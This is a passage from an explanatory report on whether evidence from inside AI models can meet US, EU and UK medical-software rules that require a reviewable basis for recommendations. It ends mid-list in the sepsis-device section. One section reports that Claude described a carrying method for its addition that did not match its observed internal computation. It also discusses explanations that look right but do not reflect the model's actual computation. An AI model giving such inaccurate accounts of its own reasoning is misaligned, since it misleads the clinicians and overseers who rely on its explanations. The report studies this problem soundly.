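# Can evidence from inside an AI model meet medical rules that require reviewable software reasoning?

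## What a reviewable basis is, and what can be seen inside a model

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. Older, simpler versions include alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Newer products use neural networks, including large language models, which learn from data how to turn a patient's record into advice instead of following steps that a person wrote. Medical software rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain still call for someone to be able to review how the software reached its recommendation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models work on the inside, have built tools for examining the computation itself, but it is far from obvious that these tools show what should be reviewable under the rules.

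Ruth Ellison, an invented patient, is 70 and has a bladder infection. She took the antibiotic trimethoprim two months ago, and last month she spent four nights in hospital for a knee operation. Her doctor's software suggests a different antibiotic, nitrofurantoin. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance for manufacturers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a very similar product that recommends an antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

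Someone checking the suggestion could ask for several things. They could ask which treatment guideline the software used, and which edition. They could ask what patient data it had and what was missing. Nitrofurantoin works poorly in people with weak kidneys, so it matters whether the software had a kidney test result. They might also want the logic that led from an old prescription to a new drug, or the software's tested accuracy in patients like Ruth. Finally, they could ask for the internal computation, meaning the numbers the software multiplied and added to produce the word "nitrofurantoin".

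The *basis* of a recommendation consists of its sources, the patient data it used and the logic applied to them. Tested accuracy is instead a record of how earlier recommendations turned out, although the FDA wants doctors to have that as well. The model's internal computation can be seen as the logic, since nothing else produced the suggestion. It can also be seen as only the mechanism, with the logic being the reasoning a pharmacist would write down, for example that the patient recently took trimethoprim, so resistance is more likely and a different drug should be chosen. The FDA's examples of logic are of the pharmacist's kind, such as matching a patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline.

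### Who does the reviewing

Ruth's doctor has a few minutes and a patient in the room. US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, a legal category that can include software. One condition of the exemption, known as Criterion 4, is that the maker intends a health professional to be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, similarly provides for human oversight. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, makers of high-risk systems must enable the human overseer to interpret the output correctly and override it. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. *Article 13* also requires instructions for the deployer, here the hospital or clinic, covering accuracy, known risks and, where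 applicable, information for interpreting the output.

An assessor who examines the product before sale has a technical file and can send questions back to the manufacturer. For high-risk systems, *Annex IV* of the same Act requires that file to include the general logic of the system, the main design choices, the origin and labelling of the training data, and dated, signed test reports. The file contains nothing about Ruth's case. The assessor has to judge how the software will behave for everyone who encounters it, and one well-explained suggestion is too small a sample for that. Under the amended dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, these duties will not bind manufacturers until December 2027 at the earliest.

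Ruth may want an explanation afterwards. *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them, but only for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and only where the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an older right. In the leading case on that right, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value.

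The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The woman had to be able to understand which of her data went into the decision and what procedure the company actually applied to them. The Court thought that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The ruling covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so it would probably not cover a patient whose doctor weighs the software's suggestion and then decides. The reasoning is still relevant to medical software. An assessor would ask for something close to the formula the expert wanted, which was useless to the woman. Ruth may need only the sentence "without the recent trimethoprim, the software would have suggested trimethoprim",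 but an assessor could learn almost nothing from it about the next ten thousand patients.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) put the problem to a workshop in March 2025. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* is a record of the discussion, not formal policy. Delegates distinguished local explanations, which account for one output, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour across all its predictions. They thought global explanations were more useful to regulators and local ones more relevant to clinicians. That is a reasonable starting point, but the FDA's list for clinicians also includes information about a model's general behaviour. For example, a doctor deciding whether to trust a suggestion for a 70-year-old woman needs to know whether anyone tested the software on women her age. Delegates also worried that too much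 detail can lower a clinician's confidence and too little can lead to blind trust.

The workshop counted developers as another audience because they have to understand faults to fix them. Developers are also the most likely to have access to the model's internals. A doctor using the software in a clinic does not have that access, and a company that builds decision support on another firm's language model may not either.

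### What there is to look at

Some software has logic that anyone can read. Suppose Ruth's doctor used a point score, invented here for illustration, that gives two points for trimethoprim in the past six months and one for a hospital stay in the past three, and advises nitrofurantoin at two points or more. Ruth scores three. Her doctor can redo the sum and object to parts of it. For example, a planned knee operation might not deserve the hospital point, but removing it would leave a score of two and the same advice. A short list of if-then rules allows the same kind of check. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place decision trees and linear models in this family of models that are interpretable by design.

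A neural network uses arithmetic that is no harder, but there is far more of it and it comes without labels. A network small enough to print could take the same two facts about Ruth. Let x₁ be 1 if she recently took trimethoprim and 0 if not, and let x₂ do the same for the hospital stay. The network computes

a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 1.5a

and suggests nitrofurantoin if y is above 1. For Ruth, both inputs are 1, so a = 2 and y = 3.

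The *weights* are the numbers 2, 1 and 1.5. Training set them and the offset of −1 by automatically adjusting the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, and they are the same for every patient. Weights and offsets together are usually called the model's parameters. An *activation* is an intermediate value that the network computes for one input, so a is 2 for Ruth and 0 for a patient with neither fact in her record. A *gradient* measures how fast the output changes when an earlier value changes slightly. For Ruth, the gradient of y is 2 × 1.5 = 3 with respect to x₁ and 1.5 with respect to x₂, so near her case the prescription counts for twice as much as the hospital stay.

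Even in a model this small, a zero gradient does not mean that a factor is irrelevant. For the patient with neither fact, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 is −1, so the max function returns 0. A slight change in x₁ leaves it at 0, so her gradient is zero. Yet if she had taken trimethoprim, y would have risen from 0 to 1.5 and the advice would have changed.

A large language model repeats this sort of step through many layers, with billions of weights, and none of its values is labelled "risk of resistance". An analyst can't simply name the units one at a time because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. Much current work therefore looks for better parts to study. These include sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many, and circuits, which are subsets of components thought to carry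 out a particular behaviour. Most of these methods analyse the network while it runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares working from the weights alone to reading a program instead of observing a computation.

Using only point scores would avoid the difficulty. The MHRA workshop report repeats a finding from the agency's earlier work that the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth, and that simpler models may be just as effective and safer. This is believable for a decision that depends on a dozen fields in a record. It is harder to see a readable alternative for software that works from pages of free-text notes, where there is no fixed list of factors to score.

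Internal-mechanism evidence is evidence about how a model computes an output that draws on its activations, gradients or weights, not only on its inputs and outputs. Performance data cannot replace it, because two programs can be equally accurate for different reasons. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, a cue that is missing when a fish is photographed in water. A reviewer can see from a description of the training data what a model had the chance to learn, but not what it learned. The written reasoning that a language model produces alongside its answer is not internal-mechanism evidence either, because the model generates it as it generates any other output.

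The "what would have changed the result" answer that satisfied the Court of Justice also comes from outside the model. The clinic can delete the trimethoprim from a copy of Ruth's record, run the software again and see whether the result changes. If that is enough for a given rule, internal evidence adds little.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the output. It is *plausible* if it looks right to an expert. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two and argued that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example was a judge who is given a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing interpretation of it, and believes the interpretation reflects how the model reasoned.

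In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside the company's model Claude while it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a valid way to add the numbers but doesn't match what the researchers saw. Anthropic warns that its technique for looking inside the model captures only a fraction of the computation, that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person hours to analyse.

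The carried 1 is also correct arithmetic, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that a correct explanation can be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way. In Ruth's case, the software might print an explanation about trimethoprim and resistance that a pharmacist would approve. Suppose the network actually recommends nitrofurantoin for nearly every woman over 65 because doctors in the training data usually prescribed it. Ruth comes to no harm, but if the next patient has failing kidneys, the same computation gives her the wrong drug with an equally convincing explanation.

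Checking whether an explanation is faithful is hard because nobody has the true account to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models. It treats validation as an open problem. In one common test, an intervention, the analyst changes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In the toy network, forcing the activation a to 0 changes y from 3 to 0 and flips the advice, which is consistent with the claim that the decision depends on a. In a real model, the analyst first has to find something that corresponds to a.

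An explanation is *useful* if it improves decisions, which the other two qualities do not guarantee. A complete printout of the activations behind Ruth's suggestion would be perfectly faithful but would not help anyone in a clinic. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) argues that regulators should ask for empirical evidence that an interpretability tool lets people detect and correct errors, rather than assume that people can do this because they can see inside a model.

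The reverse combination matters more for the law. Even if a link to the right page of the right guideline played no part in the computation, the doctor can still open it, compare it with Ruth's record and conclude that nitrofurantoin is a sound choice. She has then checked the recommendation without learning anything about the software. The link may be enough if a reviewable basis means grounds on which a professional can judge the advice for herself. But if it means the grounds on which the software produced the advice, the evidence must be faithful. The Court of Justice's phrase about the procedure "actually applied" gives some support to this second reading.

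Rules seldom specify which evidence to use in terms an engineer could apply. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes regulation in this area as requiring transparency but leaving the method open. Such a rule neither requires nor excludes evidence from activations. For any particular product or experiment, one therefore has to work out what the rule would accept as the basis, how much the evidence from inside the model establishes, and whether the reviewer could use it to check a recommendation.

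## The US exemption for decision support that a clinician can review

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took five kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Four are office administration software, wellness apps, electronic patient records, and programs that store or display test results. The fifth is decision support for health professionals, which must meet the conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020), Congress wanted to prevent over-regulation of fast-changing technologies. A maker can sell qualifying software without first submitting anything to the FDA. Software that does not meet the conditions is regulated as a device.

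### The four criteria

The FDA divides the provision into four criteria, and a product has to meet all of them:

1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals, such as the electrodes of a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
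3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The maker intends it to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The U.S. Code states the condition about images and signals before the three purposes that the software must serve. Software that analyses a chest X-ray, a heart trace or a genetic sequence is therefore not exempt, however good its explanations are. One of the FDA's examples is a program that examines an abnormality in an image and gives the doctor a prioritised list of possible diagnoses. The agency accepts prioritised lists from exempt software, but this program remains a device because it analyses an image, whether or not the doctor can review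 the basis for its list. Most imaging AI is in the same position, so a heat map (a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most affected the output) can't make it exempt.

The same medical fact can count as medical information in one form and as an image or pattern in another. A CT scan is an image, but the radiologist's written report on it is medical information. One blood glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns, and gives examples to show where data falls on it. Exempt software may use a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from a heart-monitor report, but not five successive intervals between heartbeats from the same monitor.

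The software in Ruth Ellison's case reads records of a prescription, a hospital stay and perhaps a kidney test result, all of which are medical information. If it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose her infection, it would be a device. It would be a device too if Ruth used it herself, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals.

### How the FDA has read the exemption since 2017

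The FDA's first draft guidance, published on 8 December 2017, proposed that the user should be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. A doctor can do that when the recommendation comes from a guideline, but hardly when it comes from a statistical pattern in a hundred thousand records. The second draft, published on 27 September 2019, emphasised explanation. It said developers should describe the data behind the algorithm and explain its logic or rationale in plain language, even if the software was complex or proprietary.

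The final guidance of September 2022 gave more detail about what to disclose, but most of the argument was over Criterion 3. The FDA held that software goes beyond a recommendation if it gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment, gives a risk score for a particular disease, or supports urgent decisions. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, writes that the 2022 text "set a dismal record for pushback". The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the agency in 2023 to withdraw the document. Its textual objection was fair, since the statute sets no minimum number of options and does not mention urgency. The FDA's reading also gave makers a reason to list drugs that nobody should prescribe, so that their software would offer more than one option.

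The FDA revised its clinical decision support guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists the more relaxed treatment of single recommendations as one of three main changes, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Both descriptions are reasonable. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails Criterion 3, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. This policy, called enforcement discretion, gives a maker less security than an exemption because the agency could change it without any change in the law.

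The FDA's examples of this concession include the antibiotic product that resembles Ruth's software. The agency does not explain who decides that only one drug is appropriate, even though several antibiotics can treat a bladder infection. Criterion 4 still applies, so Ruth's software may suggest nitrofurantoin alone only if her doctor can review the basis for that suggestion.

Industry gained very little for time-critical software. National Law Review noted that the 6 January text removed most of the language that made such software fail Criterion 3, but left at least one passage in place, perhaps by oversight. In the 29 January version, the FDA deleted references to time-critical decisions on two pages and recorded this as a minor correction. But the agency now excludes the same software from the exemption under Criterion 4, on the ground that a professional is unlikely to have time to review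 its recommendations. It adds that automation bias is worse when people must act fast. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is therefore a device, whereas software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk can benefit from the concession on single recommendations.

### What the FDA recommends under Criterion 4

The current guidance contains four recommendations for meeting Criterion 4, lettered (a) to (d). They are not binding.

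Under (a), the software or its labelling should give the product's purpose, its intended user and the patients it is for. Under (b), it should identify the medical information the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. For Ruth's software, this might mean telling the doctor that the kidney result must be recent.

Recommendation (c) concerns how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The FDA wants a plain-language description that is sufficient for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. It has three parts:

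- a summary of the general approach, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning
- a description of the data, so that a doctor can judge whether it represents her own patients
- the results of clinical validation studies, including any groups in which the developers did not test the algorithm or its performance varied widely

The agency has softened the wording of the first part. In 2022 it recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the software's recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the general approach, which "could include" the logic or methods. A maker who writes "a neural network, trained on hospital records" has arguably described the general approach, but a doctor would learn little from that description.

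Under recommendation (d), the output should include relevant information about the individual patient and what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. In the discussion after the list, the FDA adds that a professional will understand the basis better if they can clearly see "how the logic was applied for the patient". Its examples are matching a patient's data to guideline criteria, comparing the patient with a reference database, and using a set scheme of priorities.

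Other passages in the FDA's guidance limit what can count as an explanation, and a spreadsheet of a model's activations would not meet them. Makers should describe the underlying sources in plain language, even if the software is complex or the details are trade secrets. The software's recommendation should rest on information that the intended professional could be expected to understand independently, and the inputs should not omit anything material. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the facts most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available.

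Developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check whether their design meets Criterion 4. The FDA doesn't specify a pass mark, number of participants or task. It also lets developers use an alternative approach if it enables a professional to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

### A kidney-failure product that passes, and two products that fail

The FDA's clearest example of how the exemption works is a hypothetical software product for end-stage renal disease, or kidney failure. The software takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics from the patient's record and uses practice guidelines to list treatment options. The FDA describes the information that would let a doctor review the basis for those options.

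The intended use, user and patient population are clear. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has enough time and training to understand the guidelines.

(b) The software identifies the medical information it uses, and that information is relevant. It also has data quality requirements to help it extract the right items from the electronic record. Without these requirements, the software could apply a sound guideline to a result in the wrong units.

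(c) The doctor gets a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and the name of the guidelines it implements. The guidelines must contain enough detail about how experts developed them, and about the underlying clinical studies, for her to review the evidence behind them as well as the software.

(d) Each recommendation comes with a description of how the patient's information matches the guideline's criteria for that treatment, and the output notes whether any expected item was missing from the record. An invented example might read, "Meets the guideline's criteria for transplant referral; no heart assessment on file." A kidney specialist could check both statements using the record and the guideline.

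A doctor can review this software without evidence from inside a model because its developers wrote the guideline into the program. The medical reason for a recommendation is therefore the same as the steps that produced it. A doctor who matches the patient to the criteria by hand has essentially repeated the program's computation.

If a maker replaced that program with a language model trained on the records of past kidney patients, the screen could still show the intended use, the list of inputs and a correct paragraph matching the patient to the guideline. But that paragraph could be plausible and unfaithful, like the explanation imagined earlier for Ruth's prescription, and the doctor could not tell.

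The first of the FDA's two detailed examples of failure under Criterion 4 is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the written report and the rest of the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails because the doctor cannot tell what information it considers, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. The agency does not object to the training itself, so it seems that a learned model could qualify if the maker supplied the missing information.

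The second is software that ranks treatments for depression by analysing outcomes reported in clinical studies. Its inputs are clear to the doctor and its general method is disclosed. It still does not qualify for the exemption, because the doctor cannot get the full study reports and the software does not identify the studies that best match her patient. It also leaves out considerations such as the warnings on the drugs' labels. Even a perfect explanation of how it calculates the ranking would not fix these problems.

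### What "basis" and "intended" mean

The depression example is good evidence that "basis" means medical grounds. So is Congress's stated purpose for the review, which is to keep the doctor from relying primarily on the software. For that, she needs something she can assess with her own training, such as a study, a guideline or a test result. The FDA mostly uses the word this way. It calls practice guidelines and clinical studies the basis of recommendations, and although it also applies the word to an algorithm's development and validation, it never applies it to the arithmetic inside a model.

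But "basis" also concerns what the software did. The agency repeatedly refers to information, data and studies "relied upon", and its mammogram example refers to variables that "influenced" the recommendation. A guideline that the software never used may be an excellent reason to agree with a recommendation, but it is hard to call it the basis for that recommendation.

The exemption is probably best read as requiring a basis that is medical in content and that the software actually used. The kidney-failure program meets both conditions automatically. For a neural network, the maker needs some evidence that the network used the stated medical basis, and the FDA does not specify what kind.

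The word "intended" means that software can qualify even if no doctor ever carries out the review. If Ruth's doctor glances at the screen and signs the prescription, her haste does not turn the software into a device. But a maker can't qualify just by declaring the right intent. FDA regulations treat intent as objective, so the agency can infer it from a product's labelling, advertising and design. A screen that gives the doctor four seconds to respond would be evidence that the maker did not intend to enable a review.

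A neighbouring provision, section 520(o)(3), supports this reading. It lets the government bring exempt software back under device law if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment. One factor it must consider is whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the software's recommendations. This factor concerns how the software is used in practice, and Congress included it in the power to withdraw the exemption rather than in the exemption itself.

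The FDA's reading of Criterion 4 now takes some account of the conditions in which doctors work. It excludes urgent uses because doctors are unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a recommendation, and it concludes that a professional "is not able" to review the basis for either failing product's recommendations. The maker therefore has to make review possible for the intended user in the intended setting, but does not have to show that doctors actually review the basis or that they catch more errors when they do.

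### Would a traced circuit qualify?

Suppose the maker of Ruth's software has traced its computation on one prompt with an attribution graph. This diagram shows which of the model's internal features influenced which others, and by how much. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activations that responds to a recognisable concept. In this graph, a feature for recent trimethoprim use activates a feature for likely resistance, which raises the score for nitrofurantoin. When the analysts suppress the resistance feature, the software suggests trimethoprim instead. The software then prints: "Recent trimethoprim made resistance more likely, and this changed the suggested drug."

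This evidence arguably qualifies as an alternative approach. The statute does not specify what form an explanation must take, and the FDA accepts any approach that enables independent review. The printed sentence is short, uses terms that every doctor knows, and shows how the software applied its logic to this patient. It also identifies the key variable that influenced the recommendation, which the mammogram software did not do. The maker has tested the sentence against the model's computation, which nobody has done for a rationale that the model generates along with its answer.

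A simpler test is to delete the prescription and run the software again without looking inside the model, but this may not show whether or why the prescription mattered. The trimethoprim may appear in the medication list, a discharge letter and a nurse's note, so deleting one mention may change nothing. If the analysts delete every mention and the suggestion changes, they learn that the prescription mattered, but not whether it mattered because of resistance or because the model treats any recent antibiotic as a sign of a difficult patient. Those two explanations could lead to different advice for the next patient.

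Internal evidence might also expose an influence that the maker never declared. The FDA's single-recommendation concession excludes a cardiovascular risk tool that uses genetic variants without established relevance to the recommendation. If a model relied on similarly unestablished information in free text, such as a clinic's name that happens to predict what its doctors prescribe, a list of inputs would show only "clinical notes", but a trace might reveal the influence.

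The opposing argument begins with the kidney-failure example, which passes without evidence from inside the model. If Ruth's doctor can open a dated guideline, see the patient data and find out how the software performed in women of 70, she can judge the suggestion herself. Even a perfect graph would leave several of the FDA's recommendations unmet. It would not show whether the guideline was current, whether the kidney result was missing, or whether the validation study included anyone like Ruth. The graph could also be accurate while the medicine was wrong, because a model that had learned a false rule about resistance would produce an equally tidy graph.

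The word "independently" raises a further problem. Unlike a potassium level, a feature is unfamiliar to the doctor, and "likely resistance" is a label that an analyst gave to a pattern of activations. She can't check the label in the time she has, or probably at all. If she accepts the printed sentence because the maker's analysts vouch for it, she is relying on the analysts and their tool instead of the software. That is hard to describe as her own review of the basis, though it may be sensible, since people rely on laboratory staff all the time.

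The argument against is stronger if the graph alone is supposed to qualify the product for the exemption. The argument in favour still supports a more modest use. A maker that tells doctors why its neural network suggested a drug needs some way to know that the explanation is true, and circuit evidence could help establish that before the product reaches a clinic. The doctor would read the explanation, and the developer would keep the graph on file. The FDA would not ordinarily see the graph, because an exempt product needs no submission.

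### Six questions to ask of a product

The statute and the FDA's examples can be boiled down to questions that also work for rules and experiments outside the exemption:

1. Does the software work only from medical information, and does it advise a health professional who has time to think?
2. Can she open the named and dated sources behind the recommendation?
3. Can she see which patient data the software used and what was missing, in terms that she already understands?
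4. Can she find out which of those data influenced this recommendation and how, and is that account true of the software?
5. Can she see where the development data came from, and how the software performed in patients like hers?
6. Can she do all this in the setting where she works, without taking an analyst's word for the meaning of a diagram?

All but two parts of this list come more or less directly from the guidance. The FDA does not explicitly say that the account of influence must be true, but an untrue one would not describe what the software relied on. The warning about analysts is an interpretation of "independently". A maker could object that doctors can't check the statistics in a validation study either, but when a study is published, other readers can.

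### The federal disclosure list for predictive tools

Until the end of 2026, a second US rule requires some of the same information, whether or not a tool is a medical device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The rule, known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024), revised the programme's criteria for "decision support interventions", which include predictive tools such as a risk score for hospital readmission.

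Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, in a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built the tool and who paid for it, its known risks and limits, how well it performs, and how its makers will maintain and monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's output, the uses it is not meant for, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

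A model card helps answer the question about performance in similar patients and gives a little information about inputs. It doesn't explain why the software suggested nitrofurantoin for Ruth, and ONC did not ask for evidence from inside the model. The card's advantage is that it can cover products whose makers consider them exempt from device law and so send the FDA nothing. If such a product came as part of a certified record system, users could still look up its training data and known limits.

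In December 2025 ONC proposed to withdraw the requirement. The proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, one of them to "fully remove" the model card. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports two reasons for removing the model card: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI.

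The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back, and ONC removed 14 criteria instead of 34. ONC still removed the model card. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the source attributes for predictive tools were removed completely, along with developers' duties to manage the tools' risks and keep the information up to date. The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026.

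Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety, so low use by clinicians during care was a weak reason for the removal.

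That answer works for a hospital's purchasing committee, but it raises a problem for Criterion 4, because the FDA recommends much of the same information about intended use, data and validation for clinicians to read. If ONC is right that clinicians rarely look at this information, an exempt product can satisfy the FDA's recommendations with material that few of its users will read. Hospitals that still want the 31 attributes will have to require them in their purchase contracts.

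## What US device filings disclose: a sepsis score and an insulin assistant

Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still be sold, but its maker must show the FDA that it is safe and effective. This requirement differs from reviewability, because software that nobody can explain may still do well in a clinical study. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee, described earlier AI models as generally reproducible "even if not fully explainable or transparent".

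In a 510(k) submission to the FDA, a device maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. In a De Novo request, the maker asks the FDA to classify a new type of device that has no such predecessor. When the general rules would not make a type of device safe and effective enough, the FDA may add requirements called special controls, which every maker of that type must meet.

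### What the sepsis score shows a doctor

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can damage organs and kill. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, estimates whether an adult in hospital has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Doctors use it when they suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The FDA treats such urgent predictions as a device function, so Prenosis could not rely on the exemption. MedTech Dive reported that the ImmunoScore was the first AI sepsis tool the FDA had authorised, although hospitals were already using others that the agency had never reviewed.

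The software takes up to 22 measurements from the patient's record, including age, blood pressure, temperature and blood tests, and produces a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, includes a sample screen for a patient who scores 92, which is "very high". Below the score, one list shows the measurements that increased the estimated risk, including a breathing rate of 63 and a systolic blood pressure of 77, and another shows those that decreased it. Both lists give the time of each measurement. A third list shows the one missing measurement, albumin.

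Twelve of the 22 measurements are required, and the software gives no score if any of them is still missing after three and a half hours. If any of the other ten is missing, the software estimates it from the remaining data. A doctor can tell that this has happened from a message such as "albumin unavailable". A link marked "How does it work and what does it mean?" leads to information about how the score was developed and validated and how to interpret it.

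The software sorts the measurements using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. They add up exactly:

prediction = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₂₂

The baseline is the average score in the training data, and each φ is one measurement's contribution. The method calculates these contributions by filling in the patient's real values one at a time, measuring how much the prediction changes at each step, and averaging each measurement's changes over different orders.

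The toy network from Ruth Ellison's case shows why the order matters. Its output was 3 for her and is 0 for a patient with neither a recent prescription nor a hospital stay. If the prescription is filled in first, the output rises from 0 to 1.5, and the hospital stay then raises it to 3. If the hospital stay is filled in first, the output remains at 0 until the prescription raises it to 3. Averaged over the two orders, the prescription contributes 2.25 and the hospital stay contributes 0.75. With 22 inputs there are far too many orders to try, so the ImmunoScore estimates these averages from 100 rounds of random sampling.

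This calculation needs only the model's outputs for altered inputs, so it isn't internal-mechanism evidence. It is a more careful version of deleting the trimethoprim and running the software again. It gives the doctor accurate information about the software, but that information can be easy to misread. The sample screen lists a white blood cell count of 11.5 among the measurements that decreased the risk. Many laboratories would mark 11.5 as slightly high, and a high count usually suggests infection. The count probably lowered the risk because the baseline comes from patients who all had a suspected infection, and 11.5 is unremarkable among them. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from the list that the count is reassuring in itself. The FDA's summary warns that the relationship between inputs and output may be complex, and that abnormal values sometimes contribute little.

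### What the FDA learned about the algorithm

The public summary describes the algorithm in detail. It is a random forest made up of 1,000 decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether their blood pressure is below a certain value. The software averages the trees' answers and then adjusts the result with another statistical model. The summary also gives the minimum number of patients at the end of a branch (13) and the number of measurements the training procedure considered at each split (8). The algorithm is locked, so it does not change with use.

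A person can read a single decision tree, but a thousand are too many for anyone to usefully read at once. The description would help another engineer build a similar model, but not reproduce the score of 92, because the summary does not contain the trees.

The decision rested on validation. Prenosis trained the algorithm on 2,366 patients from three hospitals and tested it on 746 from three others. Three doctors read each patient's chart, without seeing the score, and decided whether the patient had sepsis. The main test was whether sepsis became more common from one risk category to the next, with clear separation between low and high and between medium and very high. The results were:

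| Risk category | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 | 3.0% |
| Medium | 157 | 20 | 12.7% |
| High | 276 | 101 | 36.6% |
| Very high | 33 | 23 | 69.7% |

The area under the curve was 0.81, against a target of 0.75, so a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 81% of the time.

These results are respectable but leave some questions open. The categories add up to 698 patients, not 746. The summary describes the three test hospitals as independent of the sites used for training and tuning, but its table of tuning patients includes 147 from Beaumont and 33 from the Jesse Brown VA, two of the three. The same patients did not necessarily appear in both sets, but only the third hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, was entirely new to the developers. In 99 of the 151 patients with sepsis,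 the condition had begun before the score was ready, so the software was more often detecting sepsis than predicting it.

The FDA was concerned that a low score could delay treatment, so it reviewed the outcomes of the seven patients with sepsis whom the software had put in the low category. None had died and one had gone to intensive care within 24 hours, so as a group they had done better than the other patients with sepsis. The FDA does not appear to have examined which trees contributed to their low scores, since the summary contains no such analysis.

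### The special controls for sepsis software

The FDA (2024) granted the request on 2 April 2024 and created a new device type, "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis". Later makers can use the 510(k) route, but they have to meet the same seven special controls:

1. Clinical testing on representative patients, with results for relevant subgroups and a test dataset separate from the training data.
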